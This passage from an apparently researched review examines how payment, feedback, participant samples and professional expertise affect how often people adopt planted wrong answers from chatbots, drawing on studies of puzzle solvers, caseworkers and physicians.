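The last term is an allowance for effort. Suppose a person earns 10 cents for a right answer and loses 10 cents for a wrong one, and would pay 2 cents to avoid working out the answer herself. The allowance is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points. If she would be right 70% of the time alone, she does better to accept an aid that is right 65% of the time. If the question were worth $100 either way, the allowance would shrink to a hundredth of a percentage point, and she should work out the answer herself. With no reward or penalty, the effort gains her nothing, and she should accept the aid's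 answer however inaccurate the aid is.

Higher stakes change the decision only for people who think they are more accurate than the aid. Someone who believes that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and that she would be right 46% of the time should accept its answer whether 10 cents or $100 depends on it. Paying her more will not correct her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy if that estimate is wrong.

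Real work could instead make people more likely to accept errors than a quiet experiment does, because deadlines and fatigue make effort harder. Holstein and colleagues name medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as fields where heavy caseloads make independent judgement demanding and pay may not reward it enough. A doctor with 20 patients waiting may have more reason to save effort than an online worker who has no other tasks waiting.

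The 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment barely changed how often people followed wrong answers, so deadlines may matter less than feared. None of the experiments described here tested people at the end of a long shift.

Few researchers have examined whether payment changes their results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI help. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the findings. The bonuses included 5 cents for each right answer and $5 for more than 65% right. Researchers often say that such sums simulate real stakes, but the few who varied the sums got mixed results. One team found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model.

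### Payment together with feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment had 450 online participants. Of these, 238 earned $0.20 for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got no bonus or feedback. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode wrong answers after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |
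| Followed right answers after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Share of right answers lost, chatbot wrong | 28% | 29% |

People overrode wrong answers more than twice as often and followed right answers slightly more often, so they had clearly become better at telling the two apart. Yet the share of right answers they lost to the chatbot's errors did not fall, because accuracy without the chatbot and accuracy with a wrong chatbot both rose by about half. Among people who asked the chatbot at least twice, the share lost was 37% in both groups, measured against everyone's accuracy without the chatbot.

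There is no sign that the accuracy loss got smaller. It grew from 12 to 19 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance because the baseline rests on a single puzzle per person.

The bonus and feedback may simply have led people to solve more puzzles themselves, without making them more suspicious of chatbots. Shaw and Nave instead emphasize that participants monitored and corrected the chatbot. Both may have happened, but an increase in overrides alone can't show that people judged the chatbot more carefully.

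The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because everyone who got one also got the other. A bonus gives people a reason to try, but with feedback, participants who copy a wrong answer learn that the chatbot made a mistake. Feedback also reveals that the obvious answer to these puzzles tends to be wrong, which could explain why people did so much better on the puzzle without the chatbot.

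To separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback, researchers would need one group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback. The first puzzle allows a partial test, since nobody has had feedback at that point. But only about 100 of the 450 participants would have asked the chatbot about their first puzzle and received a wrong answer, too few for a precise comparison.

### Payment without feedback

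Marcoccia and colleagues varied payment without telling people whether each answer was right. Their Studies 2 to 4 each had between 812 and 853 participants. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer about a film, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The others received only the fixed fee of £0.30. As before, the chatbot's answers were nearly always wrong.

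| Study and payment | Right without chatbot | Right with chatbot | Share of right answers lost | Declined without chatbot | Declined with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, none | 28% | 10% | 64% | 17% | 1% |
| 2, 10 cents | 33% | 17% | 48% | 21% | 2% |
| 3, none | 28% | 11% | 61% | 32% | 2% |
| 3, 10 cents | 27% | 16% | 41% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, none | 27% | 7% | 74% | 35% | 1% |
| 4, 10 cents | 27% | 14% | 48% | 39% | 7% |

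In Study 2, payment reduced the average number of questions on which people asked for the chatbot's advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six. Accuracy with the chatbot rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 28% that people achieved with neither a chatbot nor payment.

Participants in Study 2 read about the payment only once, at the start, and rated their confidence after every answer, which may have encouraged them to guess. Study 3 therefore dropped the ratings and repeated the payment rule with every question. Requests fell further, from 5.27 to 4.53, and people declined to answer more often.

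Fewer requests might explain the gain in accuracy in these two studies, but they can't explain it in Study 4, where the chatbot's answer appeared automatically next to every question. Payment raised accuracy there from 7% to 14%, so some people must have read the wrong answer and rejected it. They could have looked up the right one online, and the researchers did not record whether they did. But payment gave people without the chatbot the same reason to look up answers, and it did not make them any more accurate in Studies 3 and 4.

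This is better evidence than the puzzle experiment that payment changes how people treat advice, because a bonus can make people work harder on a puzzle but can't make them remember a turtle's color. Accuracy without the chatbot stayed at about 27% in the last two studies, so the improvement with the chatbot probably came from greater reluctance to copy it. People with money at stake were harmed less, but they still lost between 41% and 48% of their right answers.

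#### The interaction that did not appear

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that the effect would be smaller when people could use the chatbot. None of the three studies supported the second part of the prediction. In Study 3, for example, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without the chatbot and by 6 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that payment and access to a chatbot act largely independently.

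That conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In relative terms, payment in Study 3 raised the rate of declining by about a quarter without the chatbot (from 32% to 41%) and roughly quadrupled it with the chatbot (from 2% to 8%), though declining remained rare there. By that measure, payment had a larger effect with the chatbot, the opposite of the prediction.

Declining to answer would also have saved people money on average. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. The averages in the table imply that people with the chatbot would have lost 36 to 39 cents over six questions, most of their fixed fee, while people without it would have lost 3 to 8 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

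People with the chatbot probably thought answering was a good choice. In Study 2, those with money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, slightly below the 75.9 of those without. If they meant they had about a 74% chance of being right, answering was sensible. They were wrong to believe the chatbot, but payment alone gave them no new information about its reliability.

### Bonuses in experiments with other aids

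Earlier experiments on decision aids also produced conflicting results about payment. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports that overreliance fell as the bonus for doing a task properly rose. It concludes that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice", which is consistent with the formula above.

A larger bonus had no such effect in an experiment by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's chatbot, some of them with help from an AI fact-checker. The analysis covers 280 difficult sentences, and the fact-checker judged only 60.5% of them correctly. Some workers could double their pay for the hour by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

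As in the puzzle experiment, the bonus improved people's own work but did not make the aid's errors less harmful. On the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people who worked alone from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was just statistically significant. Converted from odds ratios, the results imply that seeing the fact-checker's wrong verdicts and reasoning lowered accuracy by roughly 19 percentage points without the bonus and 27 points with it.

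The design leaves some doubt about this result. Jain and colleagues ran the groups that had both a fact-checker and a bonus a week after the other groups. The 80% target may also have motivated few people, since average accuracy without the fact-checker was below 70% and people have little reason to try for a target they think is out of reach.

Holstein and colleagues varied what they paid participants for but kept the maximum payment the same. They asked 180 online participants to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images within five minutes. An AI suggested an answer for each image, and participants could accept it or choose from 16 categories themselves.

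| Payment for a right answer | Accepted the suggestion | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| 6p, however they reached it | 51% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for choosing it themselves | 13% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for choosing it themselves when the AI's confidence was low | 20% | 65.3% |

The bonuses for working alone greatly reduced acceptance but hardly changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the small differences in accuracy as highly significant, with the third scheme doing best. But the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations, and an effect of that size would normally be far from significant with 60 people in each group. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be significant even with groups of this size.

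Some of that fall was only apparent, because participants could choose the AI's answer by hand and still collect the bonus. One participant explained that when the AI agreed, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment." Under the second scheme, people also accepted 30% of suggestions on images where the AI was better than they were, down from 73%. An employer who rewarded staff for overriding an aid could therefore get more overrides without better decisions.

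None of the judge-advisor experiments described here compared different payments, so they don't show what effect payment has. Logg's participants, for example, could earn a bonus for accuracy when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, but the experiment had no unpaid group for comparison.

### A real donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision that involved real money and had no right answer. Online participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The average gift was £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

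Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but it did not measurably change what they did.

The result is limited evidence that AI advice has no effect on decisions about real money. The data are compatible with ChatGPT having lowered the average gift by up to £10 or raised it by up to about £1. ChatGPT also gave participants little advice to follow. It named a sum in only 64% of conversations, and the sums averaged £36.70, so people who copied them would have given only about £6 more than people without advice. In 87% of conversations, it affirmed what the participant already wanted to do.

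A donation also differs from a puzzle or a question about a film. Deferring to a chatbot about the color of a turtle can seem reasonable, because it may have the right answer when the person does not. But how much to give depends on the person's own values, which nobody else knows better, so the chatbot has no answer to supply and there is no planted error to adopt. The fact that people kept to their own choice about charity is therefore weak evidence about whether they would reject a wrong figure in a tax calculation.

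The stakes were probably also lower than £97. If there was a single winner among the roughly 420 people who made the decision, each person's chance of winning was worth about 23p.

### From cents to jobs, patients and savings

In experiments, small payments reduced the harm from wrong answers about films by about a third and had no clear effect on the harm from wrong answers to puzzles. If people followed wrong answers only because nothing depended on them, even a small payment should have reduced the harm sharply. Indifference is therefore at most part of the explanation, unless people thought the payment wasn't worth the effort, as someone might if offered a 20-cent bonus for solving a puzzle.

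These experiments compared no payment with one small payment, so we can't infer from them what the follow rate would be with $10,000 at stake. The rate might keep falling as the payment grows, or it might level off once everyone who doubts the chatbot is already checking its answers.

Who bears the stakes also matters more than their size. When a recruiter wrongly rejects an applicant on a chatbot's advice, the applicant loses the job and the recruiter may never hear about the mistake. A doctor's mistake harms the patient first. Doctors usually care about that without a bonus, so a 10-cent bonus is a poor substitute for their motives, but they also have other patients waiting and less time to check advice. For such decisions, an experiment without payment could overstate or understate how often people adopt errors.

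People who manage their own savings bear the whole cost of an error, so they have the strongest reason to check. But they may not learn that the advice was bad until years later, whereas the puzzle solvers who got feedback learned at once. If they trust the chatbot on pensions more than they trust themselves, having more money at stake will not by itself make them doubt its answer, though it may lead them to ask someone else as well.

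## Do results from crowdworkers and students hold for people at work?

Professionals also give up correct answers when a chatbot gives them a wrong one, so the effect is not limited to crowdworkers and students. But the share of correct answers they give up varies widely between jobs, and a rate measured in an online panel is a poor predictor of the rate in a clinic or an office.

### Different people used different technologies

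Many of the older experiments tested people, including pilots, doctors, nurses and medical students, on tasks from their own work or training, although Skitka's participants were undergraduates. Most of the chatbot experiments tested online workers, students and visitors to a university laboratory. If people adopted more errors in the chatbot experiments, the cause could be the chatbots or the difference in participants.

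Suppose a printed computer report and a chatbot are equally misleading, and each turns 20% of specialists' right answers into wrong ones, and 60% of everyone else's. Researchers who test the report on specialists and the chatbot on online workers will conclude that the chatbot does three times as much harm. Recruiting more online workers would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

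Researchers give professionals and the public different tasks. Doctors read electrocardiograms, for example, while the public solves puzzles, because most people can't read an electrocardiogram. To separate the effect of the technology from the effect of who took part, we need studies of professionals using a chatbot on questions from their own field, and a few recent studies have done this.

### What paid online samples do to the follow rate

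Online panels usually pay a fixed fee, which rewards speed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid $1.25 for a survey designed to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. Someone who finished in half that time would earn $30 an hour. In an experiment on wrong advice, people in a hurry may copy the chatbot's answer without checking it, which raises the follow rate. But if they have to type a question to get the advice, they may skip the chatbot and guess, which lowers the consultation rate.

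Experienced participants probably lower the follow rate. Someone who has seen the bat-and-ball puzzle before will probably reject a chatbot's wrong answer to it, and people who have taken part in several experiments with planted errors may also expect another error.

Inattention could raise or lower the rate at which participants adopt errors. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) gave about 1,600 people three questions that test whether participants are reading. People on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, failed about 24% of these checks, and people on Prolific, a panel built for research, failed about 7%.

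Inattentive participants can raise or lower the measured rate of following wrong advice, depending on how they answer. Suppose attentive people follow 60% of wrong answers to questions with four options, and a fifth of the sample is inattentive. If the inattentive people all copy the chatbot, the measured rate is 68%. If they choose options at random, a quarter of their answers match the advice by chance, and the measured rate is 53%.

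Some participants also use a chatbot of their own without saying so. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and recorded when respondents typed, pasted text or switched tabs. From these traces and the answers themselves, they suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had. Earlier estimates they cite, from other samples and methods, mostly fall between 21% and 46%.

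These figures concern written answers, and people may behave differently when they only have to enter a number or choose an option. If they do ask another chatbot, the effect depends on whether it makes the planted error too. A current model would probably solve the bat-and-ball puzzle, so people who consulted one would reject the wrong answer and the follow rate would fall. But the second chatbot might also get an obscure film detail wrong, and if its answer happened to match the first, people would see that as confirmation.

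Secret help also distorts the results of the group that is supposed to work alone. If 10% of that group use a chatbot that is always right and the others get 40% right, the group averages 46%. Researchers would then overestimate unaided accuracy by six percentage points, and probably overestimate the accuracy loss as well.

Automated responses are harder to predict, because a program might answer at random, repeat the advice on the screen or solve the problem itself. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) reports that data quality had deteriorated, apparently because of bots and inattentive people. The researchers hid an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the reader to name hazelnut as a favourite ice cream, and excluded anyone who followed it. Xu and Malkin found no participants using AI agents that operate a web browser, but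 they collected their data before such agents were generally available, so their result is weak evidence about samples recruited in 2026.

Selecting workers with high approval ratings doesn't solve these problems. Academic researchers are generally expected to pay everyone who finishes, so inattentive people and bots can keep good ratings, as *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with ratings above 98%, and still suspected most of those on Mechanical Turk. The high ratings of Zheng's participants are therefore only limited evidence that they were real people paying attention.

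Still, poor online data probably did not create the 80% follow rate for puzzles. Shaw and Nave found 79.8% in their laboratory and 80.0% among online participants who received no bonus or feedback. The simpler explanation is that the distortions online were small or that both groups behaved alike, although the distortions could have cancelled out.

### Caseworkers and questions about food assistance

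*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for government benefits. The caseworkers had four years of experience on average, and each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

The 31 caseworkers in the comparison group worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%. The wrong suggestions came from real language models, and the researchers picked the most plausible ones together with experts on the program's rules.

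The table covers the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

| Questions | Right alone | Right after a wrong suggestion | Right after a right suggestion | Share of right answers lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% | 51% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 60% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 59% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 41% |

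Caseworkers lost about half of their right answers overall. On easy and medium questions, they lost almost exactly the same share as Shaw and Nave's participants lost on puzzles (59%). They lost a smaller share on hard questions because they had little knowledge to lose, not because their judgement was better. Working alone, they did no better on these questions than the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options.

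The 60% for easy questions may be slightly too high. Gosciak and colleagues sorted the questions by how well the comparison group did on them, so a few may count as easy only because that group was lucky. This doesn't affect the 51% for all questions.

The experiment gives only an upper limit for the follow rate, 81.5%, because some caseworkers may have chosen a different wrong option.

Like the puzzle solvers, the caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they did not agree with it significantly more often when it was more accurate. About 37% of them also failed a demanding attention check that told them to select an obviously wrong answer. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main analysis because caseworkers have many demands on their attention at work too. Inattention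 therefore affects studies of caseworkers as well as online panels, but this check was too different from the ones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk to compare the failure rates.

Gosciak and colleagues consider it a bigger problem that caseworkers ignored right suggestions than that they followed wrong ones, and the rates in the table support this view if the chatbot is fairly accurate. A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. If a chatbot this accurate made 100 suggestions, 85 would be right, and caseworkers would fail to use 23 of those. The 15 wrong suggestions would lead them to miss only about three questions that they would have got right alone. Caseworkers would do worse with the chatbot than without it only if it were wrong on more than about 64% of the questions, which is close to the 63% for the puzzle chatbot.

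The experiment probably overstates the harm each wrong suggestion would do at work, because the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, while a caseworker in an office can check a policy manual. Participants also reported that, on average, only about half of the questions resembled situations they met day to day. People may be harder to mislead about rules they apply every week, although the results for easy questions give little reason to expect this.

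### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. The researchers gave half the physicians access to correct recommendations for all six cases, and planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to the other half.

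Physicians who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received three wrong ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. After adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnoses.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups were offered correct ones. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted difference in first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 37 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who saw a wrong recommendation was presumably larger.

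However, no group worked without the chatbot, so the 37 points include any gain the other group got from correct advice. That gain may have been small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians with access evidently left much of its good advice unused. The physicians in Qazi's study may have made better use of correct advice, since the recommendations were already prepared for them.

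The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because all the physicians had taken it, but it does show that they were still vulnerable after the training.

A Spanish experiment measured how often doctors made the same mistake as an AI assistant when they hadn't seen its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors interview virtual patients by voice in 260 consultations. In some consultations, an assistant based on a language model listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it still produced diagnoses, but the doctors didn't see them.

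When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestions 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestions and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference of 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is similar to the differences of 8 to 17 points in the electrocardiogram studies. Across all consultations, the assistant seemed to help. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without it could not look anything up, which favors the assistant in that comparison, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

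These results fill part of the gap in the comparison. The table gives the share of right answers that each group lost when the aid was wrong. For the electrocardiograms and the Spanish consultations, an answer counted as right if it avoided the aid's particular error, even if it was wrong in another way.

| | Older kinds of aid | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Students and the public | 58% (simulated flight, estimate), 61% (prescribing alerts), about a third (tissue images) | 59% (puzzles), 67% (film details) |
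| Professionals | 15% and 20% (electrocardiograms) | 28% (Spanish family doctors), 51% (caseworkers) |

Professionals lost less than other people with both kinds of aid, and both groups lost somewhat more with language models than with earlier aids. But a third electrocardiogram study, Hillson's, had a loss of 57%, and including it among the professionals would erase most of that pattern. The results also vary as much between tasks as between the two kinds of aid. The table has too few studies to show whether the technology matters, but it makes it less likely that the high chatbot figures come only from careless online workers.

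*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group some tasks that a language model did well and others beyond its abilities. On a task the model did badly, consultants who used it were less likely to answer correctly than those who worked without it. The model dates from 2023, so the experiment can't show which consulting tasks a current model would do badly. But the errors came from the model's real weaknesses and not from hidden instructions, so the experiment is closer to ordinary work than most experiments with planted errors.

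### Errors that pass human review

A growing number of jobs involve approving text drafted by a language model. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors and about the same share of omissions.

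Zheng's online workers named the planted error in 38% of faulty plans, so these physicians were apparently no better at finding errors than crowdworkers. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, since a wrong detail in a medical message may be harder to spot than a late delivery in a plan for installing a lock. The physicians' results are also rare evidence about what people overlook when a chatbot leaves something out.

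Missing an error in a draft does harm only if the clinician uses the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilot projects seldom used AI-drafted replies, and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The number of errors that reach patients is

messages × share that begin as a draft × share of those drafts with an error × share of errors missed.

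Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 messages and its doctors start 200 of them from a draft. If 10% of the drafts contain an error and the doctors miss 70% of these errors, 14 reach patients. If the doctors started every message from a draft, 70 errors would reach patients, even though the doctors missed the same share.

Clinicians might edit drafts often and still miss errors. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so a doctor might shorten one without correcting a wrong instruction in it.

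A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence against the direct adoption of the chatbot's content, but it is weaker evidence that doctors didn't adopt its errors. Copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot usually reported what a doctor would have written anyway, and comparing all the notes together would not reveal a few copied mistakes.

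### What experiments leave out of a job

Colleagues may catch an office worker's mistake before it does harm, but they may also assume that somebody else has checked. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than students who flew alone. The chatbot experiments with professionals described here tested people individually, so they can't show which tendency is stronger when a team shares a chatbot.

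Employees also use the same tool for months. They may learn which questions it gets wrong, or they may lose the skill they need to notice its errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a study of doctors who used an AI aid to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After the doctors had used the aid extensively, the share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28% to 22%. The aid marked suspicious tissue and did not write text, and a comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if the aid caused the decline, an hour-long experiment would underestimate how dependent people become.

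People at work may know a tool's record, while participants in experiments usually start with only a general impression of chatbots. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, this group saw a rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

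The general record and the rating for each case appeared together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The case ratings seem more likely to have helped, because a general record doesn't show which diagnosis is wrong.

The risk of serious consequences doesn't stop all errors at work. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. These lawyers had professional reputations to protect and could have looked up the cases. Nobody knows how many other lawyers found invented citations and removed them, so the court cases show that such errors get through but can't be used to estimate how often.

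### Direction, moderators and rates

The direction of the effect carries over best to people at work. Wrong advice made caseworkers less accurate than when they worked alone, and it made Pakistani physicians less accurate than colleagues who got correct advice. The Spanish result is in the same direction but is not conclusive by itself.

It is less clear whether the same conditions affect how often professionals adopt errors. Experience partly protected radiologists from the errors of an older kind of aid, but caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly associated with their accuracy. Among puzzle solvers, people who trusted AI more adopted more errors. Caseworkers who thought more highly of their chatbot scored better overall, because most of them had a chatbot that was usually right. These results are compatible because trust also makes people follow correct suggestions more often.

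Of the experimental results, the rate at which people adopt errors is the least likely to hold at work. It depends on how tempting the error is, whether people have a manual at hand, and whether they open the chatbot, all of which differ between an experiment and a job. The rate can also differ a great deal between groups of professionals, as it did between the caseworkers and the Spanish doctors. An employer who needs a rate for a particular job would do better to have specialists recheck a random sample of the work that staff have approved, including work done without the chatbot.
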